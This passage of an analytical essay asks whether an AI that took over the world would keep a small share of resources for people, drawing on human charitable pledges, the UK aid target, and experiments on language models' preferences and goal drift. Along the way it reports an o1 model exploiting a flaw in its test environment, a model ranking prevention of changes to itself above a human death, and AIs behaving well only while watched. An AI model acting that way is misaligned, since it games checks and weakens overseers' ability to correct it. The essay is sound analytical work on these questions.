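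If giving budgets work like this, a weak motive does better than it would if the total were fixed, because the regular causes keep roughly what they had and a new need can bring in new money.

### Promising a tenth

The oldest fixed rule for giving is the tithe, a tenth of one's income for the church. In a 2017 survey by Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organisation, about half of American Protestant churchgoers said they gave at least a tenth. The Barna Group, another Christian pollster, has put the figure for all American adults at around 5%. The gap is partly because many American adults never go to church, and churchgoers who know they are supposed to tithe may also exaggerate.

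Mormons report much higher rates, with 79% saying they tithed in a 2011 Pew Research Center survey. They have an unusual incentive to pay, because members who don't pay a full tithe can't get the permit needed to enter a Mormon temple. Members also meet a local leader each year to declare whether they have paid. But Mormons may also be more devout to begin with, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

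Giving What We Can, a group that encourages giving to highly effective charities, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income until they retire. Nobody checks on them or imposes a penalty. The group estimates that about 30% of those who take the pledge are recording donations on its platform five years later. The decline slows with time, and those who do record donations tend to give more as the years pass.

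A member who stops recording donations hasn't necessarily stopped giving. One wrote that they had kept the pledge for ten years but reported hardly any of their donations. So the proportion who keep the pledge for five years could be well above 30%. But even if everyone who stopped recording had also stopped giving, and the rest gave exactly a tenth, the group would still give 3% of its income, more than the 1.7% Americans give on average.

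It is harder to tell how much of this giving the pledge causes. The group draws most of its members from the effective altruism movement. In 2017, its non-student members gave a median of 10% of their income, while other people in the movement gave a median of 2.2%. People who already intend to give a tenth are the most likely to sign, so a gap would exist even if signing changed nothing. Non-members' gifts also cluster at 10%, so people seem to be drawn to a round number that others use, whether or not they have promised anything.

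### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. According to a count that Burleigh reports, only nine of the 256 signers had followed through by 2025.

That count appears to come from Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report from a research centre that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. They concentrated on the 43 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010 and were still living, and on 22 American signers who had died. They found that one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, and eight of the dead signers had given away more than half. "Nine of 256" therefore counts the other 191 signers as failures, even though they were not assessed.

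The count is also unfair to living signers who promised a bequest, because their pledges aren't due yet. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death". He has given away about a third so far, so the count includes him among those who haven't followed through, although he hasn't broken his pledge.

The signers who have died provide a fairer test because their deadline has passed. Eight of the 22 kept the pledge, or 36%, about ten times the rate implied by "nine of 256". On average, the 22 gave away 43% of their wealth. That figure may rise as the remaining estates are settled, and it may miss private gifts. Even so, most of these signers seem to have fallen short of a public promise they could easily afford to keep.

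Living signers have difficulty giving away half their wealth partly because it can keep growing. Of the 2010 signers, 32 were still billionaires in 2025. They had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth, but what they had left was worth 283% more than in 2010, which is growth of about 9% a year after their gifts. The 17.8% average excludes seven signers who, according to Collins and colleagues, had dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away.

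The Giving Pledge doesn't track what its members give, and members are free to leave. Fortune (2026) reports that only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and that the investor Peter Thiel has encouraged a few signers to withdraw. Only reputation holds the rest to their word, and it does so only while other rich people think well of the pledge.

Newer pledges are no more binding. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged 80% of their stock in it. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its own filing. A month later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put its value at $112 billion, though the founders hadn't promised anything more. A percentage pledge grows with the giver's wealth, so it would keep the share stable for someone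 whose giving might otherwise level off, as long as she honours it.

A giver can also keep a promise about the amount but drop the recipient. In 2006 Buffett set aside stock for charity, most of it for the Gates Foundation in yearly instalments. Lake (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* that he has since broken with the foundation, while an investigation into Gates's links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein continues. He can still give away 99% of his fortune to other recipients. The founder could likewise keep giving 2% for the rest of her life and move all of it from children to whales.

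### Commitments that depend on the setting

Some commitments seem to influence people mainly when and where something reminds them of the commitment. Deepak Malhotra (2010) studied bidders in online charity auctions who got a message urging them to keep bidding after they were outbid. Religious people were more likely than others to respond to a message that mentioned charity, but only on days when they went to their place of worship. Being religious made no difference when the message appealed to their competitive instincts instead.

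In a 2015 experiment, Eric Duhaime offered Moroccan shopkeepers a choice between keeping money and giving it to charity. They were more generous when they could hear the Islamic call to prayer. Churchgoers may choose to attend on days when they already feel generous, but the shopkeepers had no control over when the call came.

Professional life may have similar effects. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Bankers who had just answered questions about their leisure time reported winning 51.6% of the tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. This suggests that thinking about their jobs made the bankers somewhat less honest.

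Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and thinking about work didn't make them significantly more dishonest. The first bank may have had an unusual culture, or the original result may have been partly due to chance. Either way, we can't safely assume that a professional setting makes people set aside their ordinary scruples.

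The religious studies fit shard theory's picture of motives that are active only in certain situations. They also suggest that a commitment made while a motive is active can still have an effect when it isn't. If the founder cares about the children most on Sundays, she can set up her standing order on a Sunday, and it will keep paying during the week, when she is thinking about investors. If she instead decides each time a payment is due, whether the children get the money depends on what she is doing that day.

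### Values that people call absolute

A person might try to protect a weak motive by refusing to weigh it against anything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value *sacred* when people say they would never trade it for money or other everyday goods. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital director who had to choose between spending a million dollars on a dying boy's transplant and spending it on the hospital's other needs. They thought badly of a director who took a long time to decide, even if the director saved the boy.

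Tetlock also found that people are willing to make such trades if somebody describes them differently. Many opponents of a market in human organs softened when they heard that it was the only way to save lives and that poor patients would get help to pay. The hospital's million dollars might also save other patients, and when the choice is between one life and another, thinking it over seems responsible. So if the founder holds it sacred never to profit from harming children, she may reject a plan that she sees as harming them. But the rule will do less to stop her from selling the app that keeps them up at night if she can describe it as educational.

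### A share written into law

Governments have tried to reserve a share of national income for people in poorer countries. In 1970 the UN General Assembly recommended that rich countries spend 0.7% of their gross national income on aid. The figure came from now-outdated economic models of how much outside investment poor countries needed, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a note from ICAI, the British aid watchdog. The target is still used to judge whether countries are doing their part.

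Most countries have never met the aid target. Aid from the rich countries on the OECD's aid committee fell from 0.49% of their income in 1960 to 0.21% in 2000, then recovered to 0.37%, according to Voronoi (2025). Over the whole period, the amount rose from $39 billion to $213 billion, adjusted for inflation. Their income must therefore have grown about sevenfold, while their aid grew about five and a half times.

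Aid then fell sharply. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid in 2025 at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of income. That was 23.1% less than in 2024 after inflation, the largest fall on record. American aid fell by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total drop, and 25 other countries also cut theirs. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7% of their income.

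On a slightly different measure, OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall further, from 0.25% of income in 2025 to 0.23% in 2026 and 0.21% by 2028. Donor countries are not getting poorer. If each kept giving the same percentage of its income as in 2025, aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 instead of falling by 6.9%.

Britain went further than most countries to protect the share of national income it spends on foreign aid. It reached the 0.7% target in 2013, and in 2015 Parliament legally required the government to meet it every year.

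| Year | British aid as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.24% |
| 2005 | 0.47% |
| 2013 to 2020 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 0.58% |
| 2024 | 0.5% |
| 2027 (planned) | 0.3% |

The law held for five years, until the pandemic. Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, explains why it was then so easy to breach. If the government misses the target, a minister has to tell Parliament why, and the law lists some acceptable reasons. Courts can't intervene. A committee of MPs had warned that an earlier draft would give governments an easy excuse, but MPs spent only five minutes on the accountability clauses when they scrutinised the bill in detail.

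In 2021 the government said it would return to 0.7% once it was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and its debt was falling. The House of Commons approved this by a majority of 35, in a motion with no legal force. Under official forecasts, the government won't meet these conditions before 2030, although they sounded temporary. In 2025 the prime minister announced the cut to 0.3% to pay for defence. ICAI reports that the saving, £6.5 billion a year, equals the planned increase in the defence budget. The duty to spend 0.7% is still law, and that July the minister Stephen Doughty (2025) gave Parliament the required statement that Britain had missed the target in 2024.

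While the target held, it also worked as a ceiling. British governments aimed to hit 0.7% to two decimal places, so aid could overshoot by only about £100 million. Governments can also keep a reserved share on paper while widening the definition of what it is for. British ministers could meet the target without sending the money abroad, because the cost of supporting refugees in Britain counts as aid. ICAI projects that this will take a fifth of the budget in 2027–28, leaving as little as 0.24% of national income for other countries.

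Belgium is the only other country to have put the 0.7% target into law, and it has never met the target. The four countries that still meet it have no such law. Public and political support seems to have mattered more than legislation in these six countries, though they are too few to prove much.

Governments broke their promises about the share of income they would give, but they still give a good deal, which is more encouraging for Christiano's argument than the cuts are. Even 0.21% of national income is 2,100 times the millionth that he attributes to humanity. American aid was still about 0.1% of the economy after the largest one-year cut any donor has made.

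### Who can enforce a reserved share

The founder's standing order lasts only as long as she leaves it alone, as Britain's target lasted only while Parliament left it alone. In both cases, only the giver could enforce the rule. Such rules work well against forgetfulness and small temptations, but they fail when the money is badly needed for the dominant goal, which is when the weak motive most needs protection.

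A commitment is much safer once the giver has handed over the resources. The original signers of the Giving Pledge have given about $206 billion, some 80% of it to private foundations. Donors often still control what their foundations support, but they can't legally take the money back to rescue a company or spend it on themselves, and the authorities can stop them if they try. The rest of their wealth is only promised, so they could still change their minds. Chuck Feeney, whose example helped to inspire the pledge, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune before he died.

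Greenblatt expects some agents to make early commitments, but the human record suggests that a sincere promise would often not be enough to protect a share. The agent would have to give up control of the resources or leave someone else able to enforce the promise. If the landowner puts the birds' wood in a trust, the birds can't go to court to defend it, so they are safe only while there is a court and a trustee willing to use it.

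## Whether the human pattern would carry over to an AI

Any of several differences could make human behaviour a poor guide to how an AI would act after taking over the world. A trustee who has promised to preserve a wood for its birds grew up among people who kept promises, and a court can punish her if she breaks hers. The AI would have got its values from training and would answer to nobody. It might also be far richer than any person, able to rewrite its own motives, and in competition with other AIs. Experiments on existing AI systems are relevant to only some of these differences.

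### Where kindness came from

Yudkowsky thinks people became kind through a series of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours and depended on allies, so they benefited from being good to whoever was nearby. They weren't clever enough to work out exactly who was related to them or who owed them what, so they evolved vaguer feelings of goodwill, which could extend to strangers.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses empathy as its main example. Early humans needed to predict each other, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of someone else's. This modelling isn't fully separate from a person's own feelings, so we wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. In an older essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't simply give people an abstract wish for their relatives to get what they want. He answers that the brain machinery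 for mirroring other people already existed, and sympathy required only a small further change.

An AI can't take this shortcut. It has no human body and doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people as beings unlike itself. It could become very good at predicting people's pain without minding that they feel it. More generally, *niceness is unnatural* argues that a mind could do everything kindness did for our ancestors without being kind.

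Culture may have been a matter of luck too. *Human Values Are Contingent* attributes much of the campaign against slavery to Christianity's teaching that God made everyone, and says people probably wouldn't have turned against slavery without some such belief. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI is much less likely to care than an alien species is.

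Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. Nobody has shown that human circumstances were unusually favourable to it. If ten factors each made people a bit kinder, other minds would probably have ten factors of their own, some of which would also make them kinder.

Whether an AI would be kind depends heavily on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten, and a new kind of mind has an independent, even chance of having each. About one such mind in a thousand will be kind if kindness requires all ten, but about 999 in a thousand will be if any one is enough. People who aren't religious still give to charity, and people help strangers who will never return the favour, so some of the causes seem unnecessary. But all these people have human brains, so we can't learn from them whether kindness could arise without the empathy shortcut.

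Christiano also thinks AI training has its own causes of kindness. Models learn to imitate human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. Yudkowsky expects this to produce motives that match kindness only during training, much as a taste for sugar led people to ice cream. Christiano answers that the pressures on humans were, if anything, weaker, and kindness survived in them anyway. He could accept odds of about 50%, or somewhat lower, that an AI would be kind, but not odds near zero. (Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, so a model that learns from it can imitate a tyrant as well as a saint.)

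Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our motives when our ancestors weren't intelligent enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so training could remove kindness wherever it lowers the score. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. It might be for an agent that learns to run a business and scores highest when it ignores the people it harms.

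### With nobody watching

People give partly because others can see them. When nobody could know who had given, people in dictator games still gave roughly 40% to 65% as much as Andreoni and Miller's students. But those people had spent their lives among others who could praise or punish them, and an hour of privacy doesn't undo the influence of that experience. Moral licensing seems to need an audience, so it might be less of a problem for an unwatched AI.

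An AI in training is also watched, by developers who correct its behavior. It could come to care about people as a result, or it could learn to behave well only while someone can correct it. Its behavior would look the same in either case until the developers lost control of it.

Other people's power also makes us better at helping. One participant in the debate about AI kindness argued that people learned to care for each other well because those who were cared for badly objected and could often force a change. A medieval person with unlimited power might have made even their loved ones miserable. Christiano expects a helper to try something else when the recipients object. After a takeover, people could still object, but the AI would listen only if it cared about them.

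Trade would not reliably give an AI a selfish reason to keep us alive, as Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big* explains. Suppose Freedonia needs 26 hours to make a certain number of hot dogs and buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain, although Freedonia is better at making everything. But the example assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. If Freedonia could get more from taking Sylvania's land than from trading, it would have a selfish reason to take it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

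An AI might not be certain that it was unobserved. Some writers suggest that it could suspect it was in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for sparing people. If it took that possibility seriously, it would have a reason to spare them even if it didn't care about them.

### Beyond a trillion dollars

The largest fortune in the human data is about a trillion dollars, but most comparisons of how people divide larger and smaller sums cover a much narrower range. The Spanish students' prizes, for example, differed by a factor of 200.

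Suppose an AI starts with all the power that humanity uses, about 20 trillion watts, and sets aside 2% of it (400 billion watts) for people. It then expands until it has the Sun's entire output, about 19 trillion times what it started with.

| How its giving changes | Power for people at the end | Compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|
| It always gives 2% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ watts | 44 million times as much |
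| The share falls by 29% with each tenfold gain, as the Spanish students' did | 8.5 × 10²² watts | About 490,000 times as much |
| It always gives 400 billion watts | 4 × 10¹¹ watts | About 1/430,000 |

The three rules give the same amount at the start. By the end, the first two would give enough to cover Earth's sunlight many times over. The third would supply half the power that human bodies run on and leave the planet dark. An AI that gave a fixed amount could cover Earth's sunlight only if it set the amount late, when 2% of what it had was already enough.

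People's modest ambitions may not be a good guide to what they would do with vastly more resources. *The Sun is big* gives the example of an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to run the universe, and points out that nobody has offered him the chance. We therefore can't infer that he wouldn't want it. By the same reasoning, we don't know what someone who gives away 2% of their salary would do with a galaxy.

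An AI whose dominant goal could be fully satisfied might have plenty of resources left over for people. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's dominant goal would be like that. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants and even one of them always benefits from more energy, the AI will want all the sunlight it can get. Developers also have a commercial reason to build AIs that don't give up. Yudkowsky describes a security test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the answer.

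An AI with one insatiable want wouldn't necessarily leave people with nothing. If its concern for them were satiable, it would give them a fixed amount, like the founder in the last row of the table, who gives $2,000 at any income. People's survival would then depend on the size of that amount.

### Editing a weak motive

The founder can't stop caring about children just by deciding to. She can avoid reminders of them, or come to believe that they need less sleep than doctors say, but the concern may return. An AI that could rewrite itself might be able to delete a motive altogether.

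The argument that an AI would keep a weak motive is that an agent judges any change to its values by the values it has now. Suppose somebody offers the founder a pill that would end her concern for children. If she has Cobb-Douglas preferences, she refuses, because she doesn't want a future in which children get nothing from her. If her preferences are linear, she already gives them nothing at ordinary prices, so the pill would change very little that she cares about now, and she might take it to avoid the distraction. The argument therefore applies most strongly to motives that already receive a share of the agent's resources.

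There is a little evidence about how AI models regard changes to their own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between possible futures, including some in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. This finding covers only strong preferences, though, and a model might hardly mind losing a slight concern for people.

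The AI might instead merge the motive with its other values. It could rebuild its idea of kindness into a form that conflicts less with everything else it wants. The result might satisfy the AI but be worthless to people, such as a universe full of copies of one blissful moment. Other mergers could work well for us. If the AI balanced its motives as if they were striking a bargain, it could devote Earth to the good of living people and the distant galaxies to its other goals, which would lose very little by giving up Earth.

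If Anyone Builds It argues that a concern for people probably wouldn't survive once an AI begins to reflect and modify itself. The AI might also remove that concern because looking after people would permanently complicate its plans. People would take up the largest share of its resources at the beginning. An AI that fenced off a region and left people alone could avoid much of the later burden, but not the early part.

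Nobody can yet predict what a mind with many conflicting values would end up valuing. It would probably protect its dominant goal, since losing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. It is much less clear what would happen to its other values, and we can't learn this from people because they don't live long enough.

### Competition between AIs

Even if an AI wanted to keep its concern for people, competition might remove it. If many AIs build successors and fight over resources, the ones that spend nothing on people will have slightly more to grow with. After enough generations, AIs like these could own nearly everything.

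How fast this happens depends on what the AI gives up to be kind. Suppose two lineages of AI double in size every generation, except that one uses a millionth of its resources on people each time. The kinder lineage would take nearly 700,000 generations to fall to half the size of its rival. A delay at the start sets it back far more. If both lineages double every month and one waits a month to avoid wrecking the human habitat, it is half the size of its rival from then on. If they double every year, the same delay leaves it about 6% smaller. Christiano estimates that sparing people would delay an AI by about a month. That could be a trivial loss or a decisive one, depending on how fast the AIs grow and whether they have rivals.

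The usual reply, which holds only for AIs that plan far ahead, is that an AI can compete as hard as anyone now and act on its concern later. An AI that cares about the distant future has a strong reason to gain power first, so it can copy whatever a ruthless rival does. The two would then behave the same way, and selection couldn't favor either. But the first AIs might be as short-sighted as people, in which case selection would act on their values until more patient ones appeared.

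Waiting also helps people only if they survive the contest. In an extreme race, waste heat from energy production could boil the oceans, and keeping people alive would then require huge shelters. An AI willing to use a millionth of its resources might not be able to build them. Those who trust this reply tend to think the AIs would reach an agreement before things got that bad, though a single AI with an unbeatable lead wouldn't need an agreement.

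### How language models divide money

Several teams have put language models in the dictator's position. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gave various models the instructions from experiments on people, and reports that slight changes in wording significantly affected what models decided. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide sums of $5 to $15 in whole dollars. Models that reason before they answer gave more when the researchers put them in a sad frame of mind, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. Since the largest sum was only three times the smallest, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of wealth.

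*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the founder's formulas. In its prompts, a model divides $100, and in one version the other player gets only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. A model that gave up the same amount in both versions would behave like the founder with Cobb-Douglas preferences. Other prompts tell the model that it is generous or egoistic, which tests how well it plays a part.

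Models don't always play such parts well. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) used the ultimatum game instead. The researchers expected a greedy player to claim at least 70% of the money, but GPT-5.2 claimed only 47–48% on average when both players were greedy. Those offers aren't necessarily a sign of kindness, because an even split can be prudent when the other player can refuse. The researchers expected a selfless player to keep no more than 30%. With a fair-minded partner, selfless models kept anything from nothing (Claude Opus 4.8) to 36% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

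A more basic problem with all these experiments is that the model has no use for the money. When it types "50", it gives up nothing that it could have put towards another goal, whereas a student who gives away $5 can't spend it on lunch.

### How consistently models trade one value for another

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from getting a pet parrot to AIs winning the right to own property. Each model saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three they checked formed a cycle. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their most valued option over 60% of the time.

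The choices implied some exchange rates that nobody intended. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the quantities and found that a logarithm often fitted the results very well:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

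Here *N* is the number of units of something, and *a* and *b* are constants for that thing. If the values of different things add up, a model dividing a budget would have Cobb-Douglas preferences, and each thing would get a stable share in proportion to its *a*. This would support Christiano's argument. But the models chose between outcomes rather than dividing a budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether the values add up.

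The exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models: Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. Each model was given the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The broad order of preferences hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

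A 2.47-fold shift in weights would change the size of a stable share but not eliminate it. If the founder's weights went from 49:1 to about 20:1, her giving would rise from 2% to nearly 5%, and an equal shift the other way would lower it to about 0.8%. With linear preferences, the same shift could move her whole budget from one goal to the other. Trhlik and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the context changed what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects.

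It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Preferences fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

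| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging the model to do its best, against the same prompt without this | 76.8% |
| Model told it was "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work. A human professional might also write equally good essays for two charities, even if they clearly preferred one, so the result doesn't prove that the models have no motives. The last row suggests that some values do affect their work, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A coherent ranking of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model would put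 any effort into the ones it ranks high.

### Whether agents keep to a goal over a long task

Experiments on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time, more closely resemble the founder's working life. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch.

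The drift score is the fall in the fraction of the budget that goes to the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. Agents whose goal was to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Those whose goal was profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, so some of them moved nearly the whole budget to low-emission companies. Training may have given the agents some concern for the climate, but the emails in the two versions also differed, so Arike and colleagues can't be sure that this concern explains the larger drift.

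Adding two sentences to the instructions, which told the agent that the first goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely, removed nearly all the drift. How much the agent pursued the second goal therefore depended heavily on how the researchers worded the first. Goal shielding works similarly in people.

Another version of the experiment bears on whether an AI could compete now and be kind later. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice the change, sell its polluting stocks and buy clean ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, although in the hardest cases it didn't sell quite all of the old ones. All the agents were worse at selling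 the old stocks than at avoiding new ones. An AI that had put off its concern for people might similarly stop doing new harm without undoing the harm it had already done.

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they filled an agent's history with examples of it answering in nonsense, it increasingly continued to do so. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the agents were copying their own past behaviour rather than forgetting an instruction given much earlier.

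*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that newer models do better, and most of the latest ones keep to their goal under the same kind of pressure. But when they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted, they often continue in the wrong direction. This matters if a concern for people has to pass through many generations of AI.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), an agent has to add features to a piece of software over many steps while obeying a constraint in its instructions. It has a large task and a minor rule to keep, much like the founder with her company and her standing order. The study identifies three likely influences on whether the agent drifts from the constraint: how well the constraint fits the model's own values, how much pressure there is to break it, and how much material has built up during the task. A minor rule might therefore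 last longer if the agent already agrees with it.

Results like these are harder to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested. It may do what it thinks the researchers want to see, and they can't easily tell whether it would do the same if it had real power and nobody was watching.

### A test for a stable share

The goal-drift experiments mostly test whether an agent follows instructions. To study a weak motive, researchers would have to instill it through training. They could train an agent to run a simulated factory as profitably as possible and, much less strongly, to care about the villagers downstream. They could then make identical copies of the agent, which is impossible with people, and give each a different fortune.

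Suppose a copy with $1,000 spends $20 on the villagers. A copy with $1 billion would spend $20 million if it gave the same share of its wealth, and $20 if the gift was a fixed token. If its giving lagged behind wealth as the Spanish students' did, it would spend about $2.6 million. These predictions differ so much that a few dozen copies at each level of wealth should be enough to distinguish them, unless the copies vary enormously in how much they give.

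The budget would have to be something the agent could use for its main goal, such as computing time, because a large number in a prompt wouldn't give it any real resources. The largest budget might then be only a few thousand times the smallest. Researchers could also vary how much of the budget helping uses, or let the villagers' well run dry without telling the agent, to see whether it checks on them. They could also let each copy choose the training data for its successor, and measure what the villagers receive ten generations later.
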